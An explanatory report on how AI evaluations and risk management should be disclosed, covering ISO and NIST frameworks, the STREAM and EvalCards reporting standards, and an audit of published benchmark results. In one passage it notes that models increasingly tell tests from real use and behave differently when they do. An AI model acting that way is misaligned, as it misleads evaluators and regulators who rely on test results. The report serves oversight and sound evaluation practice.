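# Transparency in AI Evaluation and Risk Management: Who Should Be Told What, and When

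## Evaluation, risk management and disclosure in brief

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Companies that train models run these tests before and after release and use the results to decide whether to release a model, who may use it and which safeguards to add. Transparency in evaluation means that people outside the testing team learn how a test worked, what the results were and what the company then decided. Those people may work for a government, a customer or a university, or just use the product.

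Testing and disclosure are both part of risk management, in which organisations look for possible harms and try to reduce them. Risk managers in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine settled much of its vocabulary before today's AI models existed, and they use the word "evaluation" differently from AI researchers.

### What an evaluation is

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts in more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines an evaluation as any systematic assessment of an AI model or system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential effects.

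In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examine the claim that "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". GPT-5 is OpenAI's language model, and MATH is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Its tasks are mathematics problems, so the claim seems to mean that the model solved more than 99 in every 100. Reuel and colleagues trace the number to the model's accuracy on one version of the benchmark, MATH-500, within a larger collection of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. Another model with a lower score on "MATH" may have faced different problems. Several groups have drafted reporting standards for the information readers need before comparing such numbers.

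Some evaluations don't produce a percentage score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and search for inputs that get past a model's safety restrictions. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the model it is testing, but its findings depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and which tools the model has, so a second team may not reproduce them. Developers also run harmful capability evaluations, which test for dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack.

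### Why a score is not a risk

In safety work, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that capability tests measure what a model can do and cannot measure risk on their own. This limit is easier to overlook when a test concerns something dangerous than when it concerns mathematics.

In an example from the same paper, a criminal group with moderate resources attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses an AI model to collect email addresses, generate the malicious code and write convincing messages. Each step now takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent, more of them succeed, and firms lose more money. An evaluation might establish that the model writes working malicious code, but it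 would not establish how many such groups would use the model, how much better they would do with it than with the tools they already have, how often the developer's filters would stop them, or what a successful attack costs. Assessing the level of risk requires separate estimates of all four.

Interpreting low scores takes the same care. Testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools than its later users will have, and so underestimate its ability. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and behave differently when they do. A test that fails to find an ability or a problem is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

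Developers nevertheless rely on capability scores to decide what is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the leading companies currently set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards, hold back a release or stop development. This approach uses a measure of ability in place of a judgement about risk. That is understandable, because for some feared harms, such as people losing control of an AI system, there is no historical record from which to estimate a probability. But readers of a test result should know when a company has made this substitution.

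### The risk management cycle

ISO 31000 is the general international standard on managing risk, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Any organisation can apply the current edition, *Risk management* (2018), to any kind of risk. It is guidance, and ISO does not allow its use for certification. ISO confirmed the text in 2023, but a committee is working on a third edition to replace it.

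The process has five main stages, which Ziosi and colleagues adapt to AI as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In planning, a developer worried about cyberattacks decides what the exercise covers (the model alone or with its tools and filters), whom to protect and how much risk to accept. For instance, it might refuse to release a model that lets an unskilled person carry out a serious attack unless safeguards block that use. The company should write such criteria down before results arrive, because once it has a finished model and a launch date, it has strong reasons to find the results acceptable.

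The next step is risk identification, in which the developer lists the sources of possible harm, the events that could follow, the existing controls and the consequences. The developer has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not work through misuse scenarios systematically.

The developer uses test results mainly at the analysis stage, when it estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Besides its own evaluations, it draws on evidence from outside the company, including tests by independent assessors, data on how people use the model, and reports of things that have gone wrong. The developer then compares its analysis with the criteria from the planning stage and judges whether the risk is acceptable. If it is, release can go ahead. Otherwise the developer mitigates the risk, for example by removing hazardous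 material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, or restricting who has access. It then analyses the risk again, which normally means new tests, and judges whether it is now acceptable.

"Evaluation" means different things in AI and in risk management. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces ISO's official terms unchanged, and there "risk evaluation" is the step of comparing an analysis with the criteria to see whether a risk is "acceptable or tolerable". This step need not involve testing. What AI companies call evaluations are, in ISO's terms, material for risk analysis, the stage before. From here on, "evaluation" on its own always means a test, and ISO's fourth stage, risk evaluation, is called "judging risk". ISO defines "risk" as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad,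 but in what follows it has the narrower safety meaning of probable harm.

Three activities run alongside all the stages: communication and consultation, monitoring and review, and recording and reporting. Disclosure falls mostly under these, so it can happen at any point in the cycle. Ziosi and colleagues leave them out to keep their survey manageable. Bengio and colleagues, who merge analysing and judging risk into one stage, put such work at the centre of their diagram and call it risk governance. The activities matter because the process repeats. ISO's 2018 revision put more emphasis on how new experience and knowledge can lead an organisation to revise its actions and controls at every stage. This can happen through feedback loops, in which information about a model's tests or behaviour reaches someone who then changes a later test, safeguard, decision or rule.

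The United States has its own guide, the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023 and is now revising. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the section on intended readers, *Audience* (2023), NIST places testing throughout a system's life, so that an organisation can correct its course midway as well as deal with problems afterwards. NIST also considers it best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify it.

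### Who is involved, and at which stage

A developer here is an organisation that trains an AI model, which few businesses do. Many more are downstream developers, which build their own products on another company's model, or deployers, which use an AI system in their own work or products. One firm can be both. The distinction matters because the party that knows most about a model is often not the party that knows most about its use. *Information Flow* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of an employer that relies on an AI system to help choose whom to hire. The employer needs to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants, and only the developer can tell it. Conversely, the maker of an image generator cannot deal with deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) unless it learns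 how others have adapted its product and what harm has followed.

Outside evaluators test a model or check a developer's claims with varying degrees of independence. Ziosi and colleagues cite research that found many early "external" audits were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Governments make rules and may run their own tests. Users, investors and civil society groups mostly depend on what others publish. Some of the people AI affects most, such as rejected job applicants, may not know that an AI system had any part in the decision.

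A model's life can be divided into six stages. A company plans the model, then trains it, first on very large amounts of data and then further to refine its abilities and behaviour. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, often comes next and may continue after release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this than about how they decide on public releases. At release, the developer may offer the model to a small group at first, to everyone through an online service, or as open weights, which are files that anyone can download and run. During use, the developer and others can monitor what happens and compare it with their predictions. At withdrawal, the developer stops offering the model because a better one has replaced it or because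 the risk has turned out to be unacceptable, though it cannot recall copies of open weights.

The risk management cycle is separate from the six stages and runs more than once. A developer may go through it before training, again before internal use, and several times between release and withdrawal.

### Kinds of disclosure

The simplest way to sort disclosures is by what they describe.

| What it describes | Usual form | Typical contents |
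|---|---|---|
| A model | Model card | Training, intended uses, limitations, test results |
| A system | System card | The same, for the model together with its tools, filters and other safeguards |
| A test | Evaluation report or benchmark documentation | Tasks, settings, scoring rule, results |
| A company's policy | Safety framework or transparency report | Risks the company tests for, thresholds, planned responses |
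| An incident | Incident report | What went wrong, who suffered harm, what followed |

This report uses "model report" for both model cards and system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. The two overlap heavily, and companies do not apply the labels consistently. Readers still need to know whether testers examined the model or the finished product, because a model without its filters may explain how to do something that the product refuses to explain.

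Disclosure can also be about a test. Because one test may cover dozens of models and a model may undergo hundreds of tests, Reuel and colleagues argue for linking each published score to a record of the run that produced it and to a description of the benchmark. Such a record draws on evaluation artefacts, meaning anything a test leaves behind that others could inspect: test items, prompts, settings, run logs, scoring code and results.

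In a safety framework, a developer states which risks it tests for, which results it will regard as dangerous and what it will then do. These commitments are usually conditional. For example, if a model can give novices real help with making biological weapons, the company will tighten security and monitor use. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Transparency reports cover risk management more broadly, and at least 20 developers have published one under a voluntary scheme of the G7 group of large economies. Incident reports describe past events. Anyone may write them, and public collections exist, but nobody has to contribute. Most of these kinds of disclosure began as voluntary, and a few jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, have since made some of it a legal duty.

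NTIA also distinguished between information that developers push out, such as reports and model cards, and information that outsiders pull by getting access to the system and examining it themselves, within the limits of intellectual property, privacy and security. The agency recommended a mix of both, partly compulsory and partly voluntary. Developers choose what to include in the information they push out, and a report goes out of date as soon as the company updates the model, so NTIA wanted developers to keep revising what they publish. Outsiders who pull information can ask their own questions, but only if they have the skill and the developer or the law lets them in. If the model keeps changing, they may need access for as long as the model remains in use.

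### Why disclose at all

People who call for transparency give three main reasons. One is that others cannot interpret a result without knowing how the test worked. Reuel and colleagues observe that the burden of poor reporting falls on readers who rely on scores to make deployment decisions, regulatory assessments or scientific claims, and who are often the least able to fill the gaps. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that other researchers need the method to repeat a test, and that even in fields with sensitive data, such as health care and intelligence, testers should be able to share their general approach while keeping the data and results private.

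Disclosure also lets other people correct mistakes. An outside tester may find a weakness that the company's own staff missed, and a customer's complaint may show that a safeguard which worked in the laboratory fails in an office. Ziosi and colleagues treat such evidence as a check on the developer's analysis and a possible reason to start the cycle again. The developer benefits as much as anyone, but only if somebody at the company reads the report and has the authority to act on it.

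The remaining reason is accountability. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says in its AI principles that people harmed by an AI system should get enough plain information to challenge the outcome. One group told NTIA that investors have to rely on companies' marketing if they have no information on how companies use AI and how well it works. A safety framework also does little to constrain a company if no outsider can find out whether a model crossed a threshold and what the company did about it.

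Most commenters to NTIA agreed that people need more information about AI systems, but they disagreed about its form. Some wanted common standards, while others wanted separate disclosures for each audience or field. Several warned that disclosure could compromise privacy, trade secrets and security. Reuel and colleagues interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and likewise found that the most important details varied with the reader. An employer choosing hiring software, an official worried about cyberattacks and a researcher trying to repeat a test can each make a good case for some information, but probably not for the same information at the same time.

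## What a reader needs to interpret an evaluation result

Before releasing its language model o3 in April 2025, OpenAI tested whether the model could help people with laboratory work on viruses. It used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio that asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes a set of 350 questions in a single-answer format, where the model must pick the one correct option from a list. o3 and an older OpenAI model, o1, both scored 59%.

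Those two numbers suggest that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work, but o3 did better on the version of the test that SecureBio recommends. That version, which SecureBio published after OpenAI's report, requires the model to pick every correct option. On it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have reached saturation, the point at which a test stops separating good models from better ones. The 59% and the 44% are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. The gap between o3 and o1 matters more than the difference between those two scores, and it appeared only on the harder version.

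In June 2025 Google DeepMind published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with scores on six chemistry and biology tests. The company compared these scores only with those of its earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether any of them was good. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, which other researchers had already published. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The VCT comparison favours the model, because the experts took the harder version of the test and Gemini took the single-answer version.

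Both companies may have reported their scores accurately, but readers lacked what they needed to interpret them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to list everything a model report should contain for readers to interpret its evaluation results. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It has 28 criteria in six groups: threat relevance, test construction, elicitation, performance, baselines and interpretation. Version 1 covers benchmarks that test for chemical and biological dangers. Its drafters consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who compared the o3 and Gemini reports with the standard, also helped write it.

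### Threat relevance

A reader needs a threat model to judge what a test score means for safety. A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what means and with what help from the AI. In a sample text, McCaslin and colleagues describe a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 between them. Laboratory technique is a major obstacle to their making a dangerous pathogen, so questions about failed experiments are a good test for this threat. Those questions would be much less relevant to a government laboratory full of trained virologists. Without the threat model, a reader may take a high score on academic biology as proof that the AI can help build a weapon. A reader may also be wrongly reassured by a low score on very advanced questions if novices would need only simpler help.

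STREAM also asks for at least one sample question and answer. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) gave results for a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". As Reed and colleagues point out, readers could not tell whether these questions asked for facts or for planning, or whether a brief summary would count as a good answer. A single example would have made much of this clear, even with the sensitive parts blacked out. One question is also far less likely than a whole test to end up in later models' training data and spoil the test. The evaluators should also state whether the example is typical, because an unusually hard one would make the model look more capable than it is.

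### Test construction

The answer format alone can change a score considerably. Suppose each question has five options, and a model knows the answers to exactly half the questions and guesses at the rest. If one option is correct, it guesses right one time in five and scores 60%. If any number of options may be correct, there are 31 possible combinations, so blind guessing adds less than two points and the model scores about 52%. Real models do better than blind guessing because they can often eliminate bad options, which widens the difference between the formats. In the o3 report, OpenAI handled this well for another benchmark, ProtocolQA, by telling readers that it had turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones to make the test harder and more realistic.

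Readers also need to know how many questions the model faced. If the testers used only part of a longer test, they should explain how they chose that part, since a selection of unusually hard questions would make a capable model look weak. Errors in the answer key can have the same effect. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on several well-known biology benchmarks have levelled off well below 100%, partly because of such errors. A reader who doesn't know this may think that a model scoring at that level could still improve a lot on the test, when it has in effect reached the highest score possible.

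Free-text answers have to be marked by people or by another AI model. If people do the marking, a report should, under STREAM, give their number and qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If a model does it, the report should say which model, what instructions it was given, and whether anyone compared its marks with those of experts. STREAM cites research in which automated graders recognised answers from models of their own family and gave them higher marks. In its tests of o3, OpenAI used o1-preview, a model from the same family, to mark long answers about biological threats. It checked the grader's marks against those of a biosecurity expert and adjusted the grading in response. OpenAI reported both its choice of grader and this check, and readers need both to judge how far to trust the marks.

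### Elicitation and safeguards

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate its effect with an invented model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions. With additional scaffolding, meaning software that helps the model organise its work, it scores 52.6%. When it also has more time and the testers keep the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. A company that published only the lowest figure would mislead readers about what the model can do, even though the figure was accurate. Research cited in the STREAM paper found that a single elicitation technique can raise a model's benchmark score enough to rival that of a significantly larger model.

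Safeguards can hide ability even more completely. On OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats, the versions of o3 and o4-mini intended for release refused every question about operational planning. OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer even unsafe requests, and these scored above 20% in every category. The refusals therefore hid at least some relevant knowledge, which someone might extract by tricking the released models into answering.

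SecureBio ran into the same problem in April 2026, when it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared it with other models. On a benchmark about dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. On an invented test of 100 questions, a model that refuses 90 and gets 8 of the other 10 right scores 8% if refusals count as wrong answers and 80% if they are left out. The 8% mostly measures the model's willingness to answer, while the 80% is based on only ten questions, which may well be the easier or more innocent ones. SecureBio therefore marked in its charts the models with high refusal rates. It also found, on other tasks, that GPT-5.5 sometimes stated a refusal and then gave a partly correct answer, so even counting refusals takes judgement.

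The table sets out what a low score can support, depending on how the testers worked.

| Safeguards during the test | Effort by the testers | What a low score supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Ordinary prompts | Casual users are unlikely to get dangerous help from the product | Whether a determined attacker could get it |
| On | Serious attempts to get round the safeguards | The safeguards withstand the attacks that the testers tried | Whether other attacks would work, and what the model knows |
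| Off | Ordinary prompts | Very little, because the model may have lacked tools or attempts | Most of what it can do |
| Off | Strong elicitation | The model probably lacks the ability | What better tools and methods will add after release |

Companies need to test with safeguards on and off, since removing them doesn't always give the highest score. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two of OpenAI's tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without, perhaps because the extra training to remove refusals had damaged the model's abilities. If a model's weights are open, a low score with safeguards on gives little reassurance, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove the safeguards. SecureBio, by contrast, tested a model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, so it drew no clear conclusion about how reliably the finished product would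 refuse.

The reader also needs to know which version of the model the company tested, because an early snapshot may be weaker than the model on sale. Some aids inflate scores. For example, o3 can browse the internet, so it might look up the answers to a published test instead of working them out. OpenAI calls this contamination, though the term more often refers to test items or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI left browsing results out of its charts where this was a concern.

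### Performance and uncertainty

A percentage from a short test is less exact than it looks. Suppose, with invented data, that a model answers 20 of 33 questions correctly, on a test as long as Anthropic's private one. Its score, *p*, is 20/33, or about 61%. If the questions are a random sample of those the testers could have asked, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

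Here *n* is the number of questions. The value under the root is 0.606 × 0.394 / 33, or about 0.0072, and its square root is about 0.085. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.167, so the interval runs from about 44% to 77%. If the testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, roughly 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the model's true score.

Expert averages of 50% and 70% both fall inside that range, so this test can't show whether the model is better or worse than either group of experts. Adding questions narrows the interval, but slowly. With 200 right out of 330, the score is still 61% and the interval shrinks to between about 55% and 66%. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many questions.

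Reports should also specify which uncertainty an interval covers. OpenAI calculates its intervals by resampling the model's repeated attempts at each problem. It warns that this captures the model's inconsistency on the same problems but not all the variation between problems, so the interval can be too narrow, especially for small tests. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on the final VCT, which has 322 questions, as 52.0% ± 0.3% over at least ten runs. The formula above would give a margin of about ±5.5 points. The ±0.3 almost certainly describes how much the score varied from run to run, and a reader who took it as the margin for virology questions in general would be far too confident in the score.

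When a model attempts a task several times, its results can be scored in more than one way. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI reports the share that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts, which was 59% for o3 on the professional-level challenges. A model with only a 10% chance of success at each attempt would succeed at least once in 12 about 72% of the time, so o3 may still fail often. Reading the 59% as its usual success rate would overstate its reliability, but reporting only the average per attempt might understate the danger. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful figures in most cases, since a single dangerous answer can do serious harm. The weight the maximum deserves depends partly on whether the attacker can recognise success. A hacker can tell at once that a break-in has worked, but a novice in a laboratory may not know which of five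 protocols would work.

Readers also need results under other conditions, such as with and without particular tools, because a company that tried several set-ups and published results from only one may have chosen the one that suited it.

### Baselines

A baseline is a comparison score, such as that of human experts or an earlier model. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a score of 60% is alarming. But a baseline needs as much explanation as the model's score. OpenAI gave the rewritten ProtocolQA test to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their "consensus" score was 54%. One version of o3, with browsing and without the trained refusals, scored at least as high as the median but below the consensus. OpenAI could truthfully have reported either that o3 matched a typical expert or that it fell short of the experts, and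 each statement alone would have given readers a different impression.

Under STREAM, a report that compares a model with human experts should state who the experts were, how the testers recruited them, how long they had, which tools they could use and whether they had a reason to try hard. If the experts were tired or badly paid, their scores will be too low and the model will seem more dangerous than it is. SecureBio notes that its experts often answer only some of the questions. On one of its benchmarks, it ranked GPT-5.5 above every expert except one who had answered only two questions. Setting that person aside is reasonable, but only because SecureBio disclosed it.

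Human baselines are sometimes impractical, because they cost too much or because export laws restrict who may see the questions. Under STREAM, the company should then explain why it has no baseline and offer another comparison. For a model behind the state of the art, the score of a stronger model may be enough. A panel of experts could also decide in advance which scores would worry them. Comparing models with each other carries a risk that McCaslin and colleagues call ratcheting. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, no single step looks alarming, and nobody notices that the series has passed the level of human experts. Google DeepMind's presentation of its Gemini scores was open to this problem.

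The most useful baseline for judging misuse may be what people can already do without AI, because a shocking answer from the model may add nothing to what a search engine provides. Red teams usually stop once the model has produced something harmful, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises their reports for rarely measuring what motivated people could achieve with ordinary tools such as web search.

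### Interpretation

The final group concerns how a company got from its scores to a decision. STREAM calls for the company to report its conclusion about the model's level of risk, which evidence counted most and what evidence would have changed that conclusion. Without this, readers may assume that the decision rested on the published benchmarks, even if the company relied mainly on a study with human volunteers or on unpublished internal tests.

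Readers may also take "below the threshold" to mean "far below it". OpenAI concluded that o3 did not reach the "High" level of biological risk in its safety framework, but said that several tests suggested its models were close to giving novices meaningful help and that it expected models to cross the threshold soon. STREAM makes such forecasts a standard item, covering the next three to six months for most models and 12 to 24 months for open-weight models, which others will keep modifying after release.

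The remaining criteria in the group cover how long staff had to study the results before release, and any serious disagreement among the staff. McCaslin and colleagues point out that staff on some past releases had only hours or days. A reader who knows the review was that short will put less trust in a confident conclusion, even if every score behind it is sound.

### Rule-in and rule-out results

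Testers can sometimes set a rule-out threshold, a score low enough that they are confident from the score alone that the model lacks a dangerous ability. They can also sometimes set a rule-in threshold, a score high enough to make them confident that the model has the ability. Few tests can support both thresholds. If a test is much easier than the real task, failing it is strong evidence that the model could not do the real task, but passing it shows little. If a test closely resembles the real task, passing it is strong evidence of danger, but failing it may just mean that the testers used poor prompts.

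McCaslin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which undergraduate science students average 60%. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of that skill, and further tests are needed. Readers who don't know that the threshold can rule out expert-level skill but can't establish it might take a score of 65% as proof of a dangerous ability, or dismiss the test because a high score doesn't prove the skill.

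The invented model's 20 right answers out of 33 give a score of 61%, just too high to rule out the danger under this threshold. With one fewer correct answer, it would have scored 58% and passed as safe. To account for this uncertainty, a cautious company could require the whole 95% interval to fall below 60%, which on a 33-question test would mean 14 correct answers or fewer.

A margin this thin makes it important for a company to set its thresholds, like its other risk criteria, before it sees any results. Suppose it expected a score of about 50% and got 61%. It might now notice that some questions were irrelevant to weapons, that the students in the comparison group had too little time, or that 70% would be a more sensible threshold. Any of these points could be correct, and the staff who raise them may be sincere. But they would have had little reason to look for flaws if the score had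 been 50%, and an outsider who sees only the final report can't tell whether a correction was justified or just convenient. Scientists in other fields address this problem through pre-registration, filing their predictions and methods before they collect data.

STREAM asks companies to state whether they registered their thresholds before testing, either in public or with a credible outside body. In one of its sample texts, a company sends five conditions to the British and American government institutes that test AI models, and commits to raising the model's risk level if the results meet any three. The conditions include scoring above the expert average on at least two benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. If the thresholds are sensitive, a company can instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if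 anyone altered the text. Reuel and colleagues list hashes of private pre-registrations among the details that evaluators could report.

Developers have a serious reason to resist fixed thresholds. The science is young, the tests vary widely in quality, and a rule written six months ago may be a worse guide than an expert's judgement of all the results together. Reed and colleagues accept this, and propose that companies publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk. Companies could revise the set if they explained why. In spring 2025, they write, OpenAI already used indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not state directly how results on several benchmarks would combine to change its conclusion.

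Even published thresholds may not be comparable, because companies define and test for similar dangers in different ways. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes common criteria for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so that readers can compare results across companies.

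### What STREAM does not judge

STREAM grades how well a company reports its tests, not the quality of the tests. A company could meet every criterion by fully and honestly describing a test with irrelevant questions and a careless marking scheme. McCaslin and colleagues state this and warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe. A high grade means outsiders have enough information to find a test's flaws, but someone with the right expertise still has to look for them.

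The grading is deliberately simple, with each criterion earning one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues regard a report as sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all the criteria. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they examined came close to this. The grading required some subjective judgement, so for most tests two of the three researchers graded separately, and all three then met to settle the differences.

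Only information in the model report itself counts. A company gets no credit for expert scores that a benchmark's creators published in their own paper unless its report repeats them. The Gemini example shows why, since the expert scores were available but few readers would have gone to find them. The exception is details that could help an attacker, which a company may withhold if an independent body has seen them and says so in the report.

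### EvalCards and reporting for other risks

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on the reporting of evaluations and sorts the problems into three groups: outsiders can't reproduce results, can't find or understand them, and have no good way to challenge them. To standardise reporting for AI models in general, it proposes a short card for each model. The card lists the kinds of input and output and the languages that the developer tested, along with each benchmark's score, scoring method and style of prompt. A developer may advertise a model as multilingual after testing it in only a few languages, and the card would make this obvious.

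An EvalCard is much easier to fill in than a STREAM report, and a reader can use it to compare two models in a few minutes. It would have helped only partly with the examples that opened this section. A careful developer might have recorded the VCT's single-answer format under the scoring method, but the sample cards have no field for human baselines, confidence intervals or thresholds. Dhar and colleagues also want every card to come with a procedure for disputing its claims, with a named team and response deadlines, and STREAM has no equivalent. A business choosing a model for customer service could use the card, while an official who wants to know whether a company was right to call a model safe needs the STREAM report.

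McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks or to AI systems that improve themselves. Uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with or without AI help, are harder to cover, and the STREAM paper offers only preliminary advice on them. For safety, participants may have to make a harmless substitute for a dangerous agent, and the substitute may be easier or harder to produce. A study lasting a few days can miss what a novice would learn from a model over several months. Researchers also can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which volunteers resemble them. Readers need to know about these choices because a finding of "no significant uplift" might only mean that the study was too short or had the wrong participants.

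*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sets out a single format for reports on how companies use their own models internally. The format is designed to satisfy three regulatory frameworks, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each report has to describe the company's safeguards and the risks that remain despite them.

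## How much published reports disclose

Several research groups have measured how much of the information readers need is public. Some read a few model reports line by line, and others used software to check tens of thousands of published scores. Their percentages aren't directly comparable because each group counted something different.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

The largest count comes from Evaluation Cards, in which Reuel and colleagues link each published score to a record of the run behind it. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 results from 30 organisations. The data on test runs come from Every Eval Ever, a shared repository of results from public leaderboards, common testing software and volunteers. Another project uses a language model to draft the benchmark descriptions from papers and web pages. Evaluation Cards then matches the different names that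 organisations use for the same model or benchmark, and calculates four signals that help a reader judge a result.

| Signal | What the software checks | What the reader sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the result comes with the basic settings for running the test again | A warning and a list of missing settings | Ignores other things that affect a rerun, such as hardware |
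| Reporting completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark contain information | A score from 0 to 1 | Rewards a filled field even if the test was poor |
| Provenance | Who reported the result, and which risks the benchmark carries | A label for the developer, an outside party or both together | Relies on the reporters' own account of their relationship |
| Comparability | Whether two or more reports of the same result agree | A warning if scores differ by more than 5%, with the settings that differ | Uses one threshold for every test and ignores chance variation |

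For an ordinary benchmark, the software that computes the reproducibility signal checks for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. If the model acts as an agent, taking a series of steps with tools, the software also checks for details of the program that runs the model, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Even with these few requirements, 48,698 of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method (96.5%) lacked at least one setting. The length limit was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. No agentic result included the plan or the limits. Someone repeating such a test has to guess the missing settings, and a wrong guess can change the score. For example, a model that reaches the length limit before it finishes reasoning may get no marks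 for a problem it could have solved.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside party had published a result. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' records contained none. Part of that gap may exist because testing software can save its settings automatically, while a figure copied from a company's announcement has no such log.

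A setting can also be missing from the database even though someone published it, for example in a PDF that nobody has converted. Reuel and colleagues accept that some fields are empty because nobody captured the information, but argue that any other platform drawing on the same sources would have the same gaps. The gaps fairly reflect what a reader of those sources would find, but they are weaker evidence of what developers have written down somewhere.

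The median benchmark had a documentation completeness score of 10.7%, or three of 28 fields, but this partly reflects how much of the project's own work is unfinished. The project had drafted descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. These descriptions supply many of the 28 fields, so the median benchmark is almost certainly one of the 424 without one. Some of those 424 may be thoroughly documented in their creators' own papers. One of the fields left empty for every benchmark records whether the model or benchmark is still in active use. The project added this field itself and relies on developers to volunteer the information.

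The comparability findings are limited in a different way, because few results can be compared. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. That party usually seems to have been someone other than the developer, since developers were the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. Among the remaining 900 or so pairs, the parties' scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. Reuel and colleagues found such differences in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric. The higher figure is probably the better guide to how often separate measurements disagree, since results on different metrics can't be compared. However, some of the 94 differences may be noise, because a test with 33 questions can easily produce a gap of more than 5 points by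 chance.

### Two views of the same record

The project's list of what to report came from a review of 52 papers, which the researchers followed with interviews between February and April 2026. The abstract reports 10 interviews and the main text reports 12. The main text is probably right, because it labels seven technical staff T1 to T7 and five policy staff P1 to P5. The two also differ on the number of results (101,843 and 101,955), but too slightly to affect the conclusions.

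Nearly all the technical evaluators worried about whether they could rerun a test. Every policy participant wanted to know who had reported a score, and mainly policy staff asked whether the documentation was good enough to interpret the score. Both groups worried about comparing scores from different set-ups. The policy participants also said people in their position have little time to piece together technical details.

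Evaluation Cards therefore offers two views of each record. The research view lists the missing settings by name, shows how set-ups differed and, if a language model did the marking, describes how that model was configured. The summary view, which readers see first, puts the same information in plain language. For a missing setting, it displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also briefly notes what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Neither view gives a grade or a pass mark, because the project aims to make omissions visible and leave the judgement to the reader.

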